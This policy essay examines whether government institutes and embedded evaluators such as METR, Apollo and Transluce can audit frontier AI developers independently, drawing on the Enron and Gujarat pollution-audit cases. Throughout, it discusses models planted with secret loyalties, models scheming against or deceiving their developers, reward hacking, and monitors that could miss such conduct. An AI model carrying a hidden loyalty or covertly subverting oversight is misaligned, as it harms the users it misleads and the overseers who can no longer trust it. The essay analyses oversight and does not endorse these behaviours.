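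On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. PBS News published the story as *AP sources* (2026), and La Nación published it as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The story relies on two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. The claim is therefore less certain than the resignations or the missing reports. At the time, the centre still had no permanent director and was still not publishing its research.

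Critics of the arrangement worry that the executive branch is politicising decisions about matters as serious as bioweapons, and that someone could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice sees a wider effort to treat model safety as a national-security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks officials should explain such decisions in public.

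Others told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring CAISSI prominence and perhaps money. This argument has some merit. CAISSI's distance from the president didn't protect it in the spring, and left it with little say over Mythos. Britain's example is also encouraging, because Jade Leung is both UK AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute still publishes.

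But UK AISI was publishing regularly when it was close to the prime minister, whereas officials had already stopped CAISSI from publishing by the time it became close to political leaders. As long as CAISSI publishes nothing, outsiders will learn nothing from its tests, even if more money improves them. Closeness is also most dangerous when the person who benefits from the loyalty works in the White House.

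### Dependence on developers for access

Regulatory capture could begin with an institute's dependence on developers for access to their models. An institute that relies on voluntary agreements has a reason to avoid upsetting developers, since they can stop sending it models. Even if no developer makes a threat, staff could learn which questions cause trouble and stop asking them.

Some facts suggest that UK AISI may be reluctant to criticize the developers it tests. The Star reports that the institute keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders can't tell whether it is being discreet or timid. The British government also wants more from developers than access to their models. When the Treasury announced an extra £120 million for UK AISI, it also welcomed up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new government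 biosecurity laboratory. The credits don't go to UK AISI, but they give ministers a reason to stay on good terms with two companies that the institute tests. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, the journalist Ros Taylor (2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

UK AISI has repeatedly embarrassed the developers. It says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude and Gemini. Its testers needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking tips. OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none from CAISI.

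This is good evidence that the institute doesn't go easy on companies when it tests safeguards, but weaker evidence that it would be as strict when testing a model for loyalties. A developer can fix a hole in its safeguards and thank the tester for finding it, and Xander Davies, who leads the UK team, says companies do strengthen their systems with its help. But telling a company that somebody has trained its model to serve the chief executive would be an accusation. A finding that UK AISI published over a developer's objection would be better evidence of its independence.

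Developers' attitude to CAISI is also ambiguous. OpenAI argued for preserving the agency's powers and giving it more resources. The company may want a competent tester. It may also prefer to be tested by a small agency that can't block a release, rather than by the national-security officials who were competing for the job.

CAISSI also relies on industry for some of its tools. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses, published a benchmark it had developed with the centre. The benchmark has 600 questions on chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses. The government chose the subject, and Scale evaluated about 30 models itself, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. This division of work is sensible for an agency with $10 million, but a test for loyalties would need more independence if the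 company building it also sold services to the developer under suspicion.

A foreign auditor's access also depends on the developer's government. In April, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to an earlier version of Mythos. An order barring all foreign nationals, like the June order against Anthropic, could shut out a British auditor even if the developer wanted to cooperate.

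### Staff who move between institutes and developers

Most people who know how to audit a frontier model learned by building one. The AI Security Institute lists leaders who have run teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance team. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led OpenAI's work on model alignment. Because of this experience, they know where a company keeps its records and can recognise a bad explanation, but they may also have friends at the companies they audit.

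Shareholdings are the simplest conflict of interest to remove. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair and an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined the institute, a choice he called "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and in May 2026 it was on course for a valuation of $900 billion.

Auditors' future jobs are a harder conflict of interest to deal with than their shares, which they can sell. Below the senior leaders, UK AISI's staff earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down pay packages worth millions to work there. Some people call this a government "tour of duty", a phrase that Michael Kratsios, the president's top science official, also used when he told Congress that CAISI needed more money. When the tour ends, the obvious next employer is a frontier developer. An auditor who expects to apply to a company next year may hesitate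 to accuse its leadership.

The evidence is mostly about staff moves between employers. No public case shows that ties to a former or future employer softened a finding at either institute. Burns's dismissal also shows how a real concern about conflicts of interest can serve another purpose. If working for Anthropic were disqualifying, the White House could have adopted a general rule saying so before it hired him. Removing one director during its feud with Anthropic gave the White House more control over the auditor, whether or not it addressed the conflict of interest.

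### Political direction from above

The best evidence of auditor capture, by any route, is what happened to CAISI. Officials needed no new law to remove its director and stop its reports, because it is a small office inside a department that answers to the president. Other agencies have also taken over some of its work. The June order authorizes the director of the National Security Agency to set classified standards for testing AI models' cyber abilities and to decide which models meet them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that outsiders cannot then catch mistakes. The administration has not said what its testing framework contains, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

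Meanwhile, the White House has encouraged companies to arrange their own checks. Developers promised the White House they would hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, as iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reported in December. Logan Koepke of the civil-rights nonprofit Upturn asked what role that leaves for government testing.

No comparable instruction to UK AISI has become public, but the institute could receive one, since it is a research organisation inside a ministry. The AI Office is less exposed to any single national government, but its leadership is still political. It has had its enforcement powers only since August, so there is little record to judge.

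Congress could give CAISI some protection. A House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it, although the sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of its parent institute. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department, because the department's main mission, economic growth, can conflict with safety.

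In 2026 the White House left CAISSI in place but told it to stop publishing. Writing the centre into law would make it harder to abolish. It would prevent another such order only if the law included a duty to publish.

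## Nonprofit and commercial evaluators inside the developers

Private groups have tested frontier models for several years, usually shortly before release. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) got more than test access when it reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports. According to METR (2025), Anthropic gave it internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. This inside evidence still came from the company METR was reviewing.

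In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer's offices and systems. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, makes the case for them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks appear while a company uses a model in-house, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

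This argument is at least as strong for secret loyalties, since a loyal in-house model could pass on its loyalty before any outsider tested it.

### Who the evaluators are

METR, Transluce and SecureBio are nonprofits. METR assesses advanced models and their risks, Transluce builds tools for understanding how models behave, and SecureBio works on biological threats. Goodfire and Faculty are companies. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, and Faculty is the AI business of the consultancy Accenture.

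A nonprofit has no shareholders who would gain from pleasing a developer. Goodfire's position is more awkward, because a company that might sell itself to a developer has a strong reason to stay on good terms with it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

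The embedded teams are also small. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo planned to send six to OpenAI. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners with rotating staff.

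The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in supports him. Three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI, according to the magazine Mother Jones, and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned that these agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. An investigation of a loyalty would have an extra problem if the agents ran on the suspect developer's own model, because that model would be helping to audit itself.

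### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October 2026. According to the Singapore broadcaster CNA, the six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may share other information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

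METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can redact material that falls within narrow categories it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says the redaction categories include the same three subjects that are off limits to METR. None of those would stop METR from reporting that someone had rewarded a model for favouring a politician. But Infobae reports that Anthropic considers some details of computing and training too commercially sensitive to publish. If a redaction category covers training details, METR might be able to announce that it had found such a loyalty but not publish the proof.

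Excluding legally privileged information could also hide a loyalty. Companies normally keep their lawyers' advice confidential, but an executive who wanted to conceal an instruction could try to send it through the legal department. METR would struggle to tell whether the company had applied the privileged label honestly.

Anthropic is building three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information than those in the bottom tier and can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. Those in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in the bottom tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says that after this review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more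 freedom to publish. The company is also arranging for Faculty to test its models and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

Anthropic says that an evaluator of frontier models needs expertise, financial and operational independence, access to information about how the models were trained, and freedom to publish without prior restraint. SecureBio's current terms do not give it that freedom to publish.

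The agreement with METR is better than what the companies first wanted. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly called for private interviews with developers' staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

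The companies' fears are reasonable. Evaluators could take what they learn to a rival, and a training method can be a valuable secret. An auditor may also need to see that method, so some disputes over redactions would occur even if everyone acted in good faith.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI had tried a smaller version in the summer. CNA reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for three weeks and agreed to publish only a broad summary. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

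Apollo's pilot has the most detailed public terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate subversion, by which Apollo means a model undermining the alignment or control of itself or its successors. OpenAI's announcement turns this into four claims for Apollo to check:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
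2. Strong tests do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

For these claims, Apollo gets relevant code and data, along with reinforcement learning results that include the rewards and any available reasoning, and it can query intermediate checkpoints. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but has promised not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

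OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. The evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

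METR will assess misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and it has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring as well. For the first assessment, METR can sample checkpoints, read records of what the model did, and choose what to look for within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed in October. In that proposal, METR wrote that independent experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, including the training code.

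Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task). Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will publish a record of the requests and refusals.

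The agreement forbids Transluce to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. The full findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce describes as independent. So if Transluce found a loyalty in an internal model, the committee would learn of it but the public wouldn't. Telling only the committee might be enough if the culprit were an engineer, but it would be a serious weakness if the culprit had influence over the board.

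Goodfire will use its interpretability tools to monitor and debug training runs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, so Goodfire probably isn't acting as an auditor.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
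|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Approved staff for six weeks |
| What it sees | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams do | Code, data, rewards and checkpoints relevant to four claims | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| What the developer can withhold | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Anything infeasible to share, risky for security or protected as intellectual property | Any further access Transluce requests |
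| Contact with employees | They may share information as with a colleague | Employees OpenAI has authorised | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
| What the developer can redact | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

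The main difference is that METR can see whatever Anthropic hasn't excluded, whereas OpenAI's evaluators can see only what OpenAI has listed. An auditor looking for a hidden loyalty often can't name the records it needs, because it doesn't know they exist. METR staff at Anthropic could come across a strange dataset while looking for something else, but Apollo would probably have to know enough to ask for it.

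OpenAI's right to redact Transluce's report is also very broad, since almost any evidence of a loyalty would be non-public information. But Transluce can tell readers when redactions affected its conclusions, which METR and Redwood had no right to do in the summer.

### The dispute over employee-like access

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September. Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. She also said that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate and has given each group different terms.

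OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what evaluators learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

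That reply supports calling the pilots a useful start, but it doesn't show that they fulfil Altman's promise. Mowshowitz takes a similar view. He is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody forced it to. But he notes that it presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement developers signed in September, and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

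In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI treated the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

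OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports Chen's claim that the evaluators have access to the company's largest training run so far, its transcripts, its monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. Chen was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions during the negotiations. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused.

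Their accounts are closer than their tone suggests. Chen described a reinforcement learning run, which is one part of training. A very large run may well be the best place to look for a model that has learned to deceive its developer, but it isn't enough when looking for a planted loyalty, because the evidence of who planted it could be in the pre-training data or in a contractor's examples.

Confining an audit to one run can make a clean report much less informative. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a clean report from an auditor with a 0.8 chance of getting the relevant records lowered an observer's suspicion from 5% to 3.1%. If that restriction reduced the chance to 0.3 and nothing else changed, suspicion would fall only to 4.3%.

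It will take time to find out who was right. In early December, Apollo's final report had no publication date and Transluce's six weeks had just begun.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company accused them of leaking confidential material, as Riley reported in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three responded to the allegations in a letter and that OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement.

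All three had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated it. After their dismissal, the three said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluation. When OpenAI announced the November pilots, Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

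These facts don't establish that OpenAI dismissed anyone for talking to evaluators. A company is entitled to dismiss staff who leak secrets, and former employees in a dispute with it aren't neutral witnesses. The case has little bearing on auditing if the material went to a journalist or a competitor, but if it went to an evaluator whom OpenAI had invited in, other employees would have good reason to keep quiet.

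The effect on staff may not depend on the answer. If an OpenAI engineer wanted to report a strange request from the chief executive's office but wasn't on the approved list, approaching Apollo would bring OpenAI into the conversation. Infobae also reports that the evaluators must keep a record of formal conversations. Both rules help protect trade secrets, but they also mean the company could find out who had spoken. The engineer would already know that OpenAI had recently dismissed three people over confidential material.

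Anthropic's instruction that employees may treat METR as colleagues is much better for this engineer. An explicit right to a private interview, which METR requested in its October proposal, would improve it further.

### Whose intentions the audits test

Even if Apollo got everything it wanted, it might miss the most worrying kind of secret loyalty. OpenAI says Apollo will assess whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly defines scheming as models covertly subverting their developers to pursue unintended goals.

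This covers a rogue employee or a foreign intelligence service, because either would be making the model work against its developer. But if OpenAI's leaders had planted the loyalty themselves, a model that quietly served them would be doing what its developer intended, and Apollo could correctly report that it had found no subversion. The same would be true if the leaders had planted a loyalty to a government that was pressuring them.

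One could object that a company's intentions are what it has published, not what its chief executive privately wants. On that reading, a secret loyalty to the chief executive would violate the model spec, and Apollo's question would cover it. Some of Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI suggests this reading, because it compared models' behaviour with the *stated* preferences of OpenAI's leadership, and a leader who had planted a loyalty would probably not have stated it.

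The objection is good, but it only fixes the definition. Apollo's four claims are about subversion, and a model can be loyal without subverting anything. It could give users slightly worse advice whenever good advice would hurt its beneficiary, and this would go undetected if nobody had set up the monitors to detect it. The model wouldn't need to disable a monitor or sabotage its successor.

Apollo might still find such a loyalty by accident. Its staff will examine training data and rewards to check whether training rewarded subversion, and they could also find that somebody had rewarded praise of a particular person. Following that lead would be harder because OpenAI could say that the relevant records fell outside the four claims. Apollo also couldn't publish an employee's explanation without independent proof or an attestation from OpenAI, the company under suspicion, though it could tell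 readers if OpenAI refused to attest.

None of the other announced assignments explicitly includes checking for loyalty to the developer's own leaders, but some come closer than others. Faculty's planned work for Anthropic includes assessing whether models behave as intended, which raises the same question about whose intentions count. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation, and a loyal model might well deceive or manipulate users. But its task is to judge the quality of those tests, and it has six weeks. METR can choose to look for loyalties at OpenAI, but only in the one run it is assessing.

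METR's agreement with Anthropic is the most suitable. A loyalty to Anthropic's leadership would plainly count as a risk, METR can look beyond a single training run, and Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. However, METR may not be looking for such a loyalty, and the agreement gives it no compulsory power. Leaders with something to hide could try to end the arrangement, although doing so suddenly would attract attention.

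Apollo's *Principles* propose that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, so a developer could add a fifth claim that no part of training secretly favoured a person, company or state. Evaluators would then check the model against its published spec and search the data, rewards and instructions for an unexplained beneficiary. But they could test this claim only if the developer made it, and a leader who had planted a loyalty in the model would prefer to omit it. A standard list of claims would therefore be safer than one that each company negotiates.

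### Google, Meta and xAI

There is less evidence about other developers. Google, Meta and xAI signed the same White House agreement on independent evaluation as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to UA.News. The agreement commits them to assessments but doesn't specify which records an evaluator may see.

Google and Meta also have some experience of outside review. They took part, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in the exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR says the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR was studying misaligned AI agents inside the companies, not searching for loyalties that the companies themselves had planted.

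xAI, whose own explanation of Grok 4's behaviour is still the only one the public has, was not among the four participants.

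## Who appoints, pays and licenses the auditor

When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, ordinary business pressure may be enough to make the auditor go easy on it, even without a bribe. The best-known example is Enron, a Texas energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms.

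### How a client can bend an audit

A company that can pick its auditor will tend to pick a lenient one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a study of pollution audits in India, explains that auditors then gain from a reputation for leniency, because it helps them win other clients too. They also compete on price, and when everyone knows what the report will conclude, an auditor can charge the least by skipping the measurements.

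An auditor wants its clients to hire it again. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew Enron's accounting was aggressive, but they noted that it could pay Andersen $100 million a year in fees, and they kept it. Credit ratings provide more systematic evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

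A client can also pressure its auditor through other contracts with the same firm. A company that dismisses its auditor has to explain why, whereas ending a consulting contract looks like a normal commercial decision. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services.

An auditor who owns shares in a client can lose money by publishing bad news about it. American rules already prohibited auditors from owning such shares, so this wasn't the problem at Enron. The hope of a later job may have mattered more. Enron's chief accounting officer and several of his colleagues had come from Andersen, so the auditors were questioning people they used to work with and could see that a good relationship might lead to a job at Enron.

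Andersen also had permanent offices inside Enron's headquarters. Its staff had the kind of access that embedded AI evaluators are now asking for, but the access didn't make them independent. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's transactions, Enron complained and Andersen took him off its Enron work.

An auditor under these pressures may sincerely believe the report is fair. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that people deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try.

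Enron's collapse exposed the failure of its auditor, Arthur Andersen. But a model with a secret loyalty might work well for years without giving anyone cause to reopen its audit, so an auditor who is lenient with an AI developer would have less reason to fear being caught than a lenient financial auditor.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as the investigation advanced, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after Andersen had lost its clients. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 in response to Enron and other scandals.

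The Act addressed most of the pressures described above. It took the choice of auditor away from the managers who prepare the accounts and gave it to a committee of independent directors. It stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and it required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to another partner after five years. It also barred an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer had worked on that audit for the firm during the previous year.

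The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that registers auditors, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. Listed companies fund the board through a compulsory fee.

The audited company still hires and pays its auditor. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of forcing companies to change audit firms periodically, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

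It's hard to measure how well the Act worked, because its provisions were introduced together and Andersen's collapse had already frightened other firms. The best evidence concerns inspections. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, so *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors who could be inspected with auditors who could not. Those who could be inspected were more likely to warn that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls.

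Inspectors need protection from the same pressures as auditors. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after its staff used confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. They got the lists from people who worked at the PCAOB or had recently left it for KPMG.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 2013, Duflo and colleagues had just tested a reform that fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. They knew of no enacted reform that had done so.

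From 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the state's pollution control board. The scheme looked strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its licence for an inaccurate report.

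Everyone involved still thought the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably making up readings.

The researchers and the board took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and, by lot, put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

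1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report concluded.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The study calls these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

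Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found 59% of the plants over it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal, though some false reporting continued. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms.

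As a rough estimate from the study's figures, for every 100 violations that the back-checks found, auditors reported 35 to the regulator under the old rules and 86 under the new ones. If an AI auditor's candour rose from 0.35 to 0.86, a clean report in the earlier illustrative calculation would lower suspicion from 5% to 3.2%, rather than to 4.3%. Nobody knows whether AI evaluators would respond as strongly as pollution auditors did, but the comparison shows how much the terms of employment could matter.

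Plants also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the way the board punished violations, which gave the worst polluters the most reason to expect it to act on an honest audit. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly over.

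The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised. About 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year under either system. The study lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors might eventually learn to collude with the people checking them. They estimate, very tentatively, that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

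Gujarat's pollution control board kept this approach. It approved random assignment, a set fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012, and put the changes into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds studies of development programmes. J-PAL reports that software now picks the auditor, leaving officials and auditors no discretion, and that plants pay a fixed cost. Polluters are therefore paying for their audits again, but they can no longer choose the auditor or change the fee.

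### What would work for AI auditors

Fixed pay from a central fund would be easy to copy for audits of frontier models. The fund would pay a rate set in advance, so the developer could not reward a favourable report. The rate has to cover the cost of the work, or auditors will cut back on checks, as they did in Gujarat.

Random assignment is harder in AI because there are so few qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, while one organization, METR, is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI. A draw from three or four candidates would be predictable, and some of them might have ties to the developer. But the main benefit comes from taking the choice away from the company. An outside body could do that without a lottery, by excluding auditors with conflicts of interest and choosing among the rest.

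The auditor's assignment should probably last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest this for complex audits where the auditor must first learn how the client works. A training pipeline is at least as complicated as a set of accounts. A long assignment needn't make the auditor dependent on the company if the company can't end it.

Back-checks are the hardest part to transfer, because nobody can measure a model's loyalty the way a technician can remeasure the smoke from a chimney. A second auditor could examine the same training records, which would expose a first auditor who had ignored something obvious. But if both found nothing, they might both have missed a problem.

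Duflo and colleagues mention an alternative from economic theory, proposed by David Rahman, in which the overseer secretly changes the thing under inspection and checks whether the inspector reports the change. For AI, the overseer could include a model with a planted loyalty among those the auditor receives, much as a red team does in an auditing game. This would test the auditor's skill, and also its candour if it couldn't tell the planted loyalty from a real one. However, the developer would have to help prepare the model, and leaders with something to hide could tell the auditor which one it was.

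Accuracy bonuses would need the same planted cases. Paying auditors for every loyalty they reported would encourage false reports, so a sensible bonus would also reward them for clearing models that the overseer knew had no such loyalty.

The experiment also relied on a regulator that could shut a plant down. Most AI auditors don't report to anyone with comparable power over a developer, although the EU's AI Office can now impose fines. The pollution board also wasn't a polluter itself. If the government is the one under suspicion, a body it controls shouldn't choose the auditor.

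### Who pays AI evaluators now

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, which is being paid by the companies it assesses. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Most of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract to give the EU's AI Office technical help.

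METR does accept free use of the companies' models. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. The investigators used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. Free credits don't make METR richer, but it would find an investigation of that size much harder to afford without them.

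METR's donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew and Packard foundations, the UK's AI Security Institute and people from the trading firm Jane Street. It has also received money from Schmidt Sciences and through recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Some of these donors have links to Anthropic. Jane Street has invested in the company. Jaan Tallinn, the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, the founder of Schmidt Sciences, also invested in that round. METR publishes its donors' names but not their shareholdings, so readers can't tell from the list who stands to lose if it criticises Anthropic. There is no evidence that any donor has influenced a METR report, and having many donors makes it easier for METR to survive losing one. Publishing the larger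 donors' stakes in developers would still be an improvement, and would take little effort.

Refusing the companies' money also doesn't remove the pressure on auditors who may later want jobs there. Barnes, METR's founder, says METR has to compete with frontier developers to hire the staff it needs.

It also leaves private evaluators dependent on developers for access, as the government institutes are. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California state assembly member, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." The need for access can compromise an AI evaluator's independence, as the audit fee did Andersen's.

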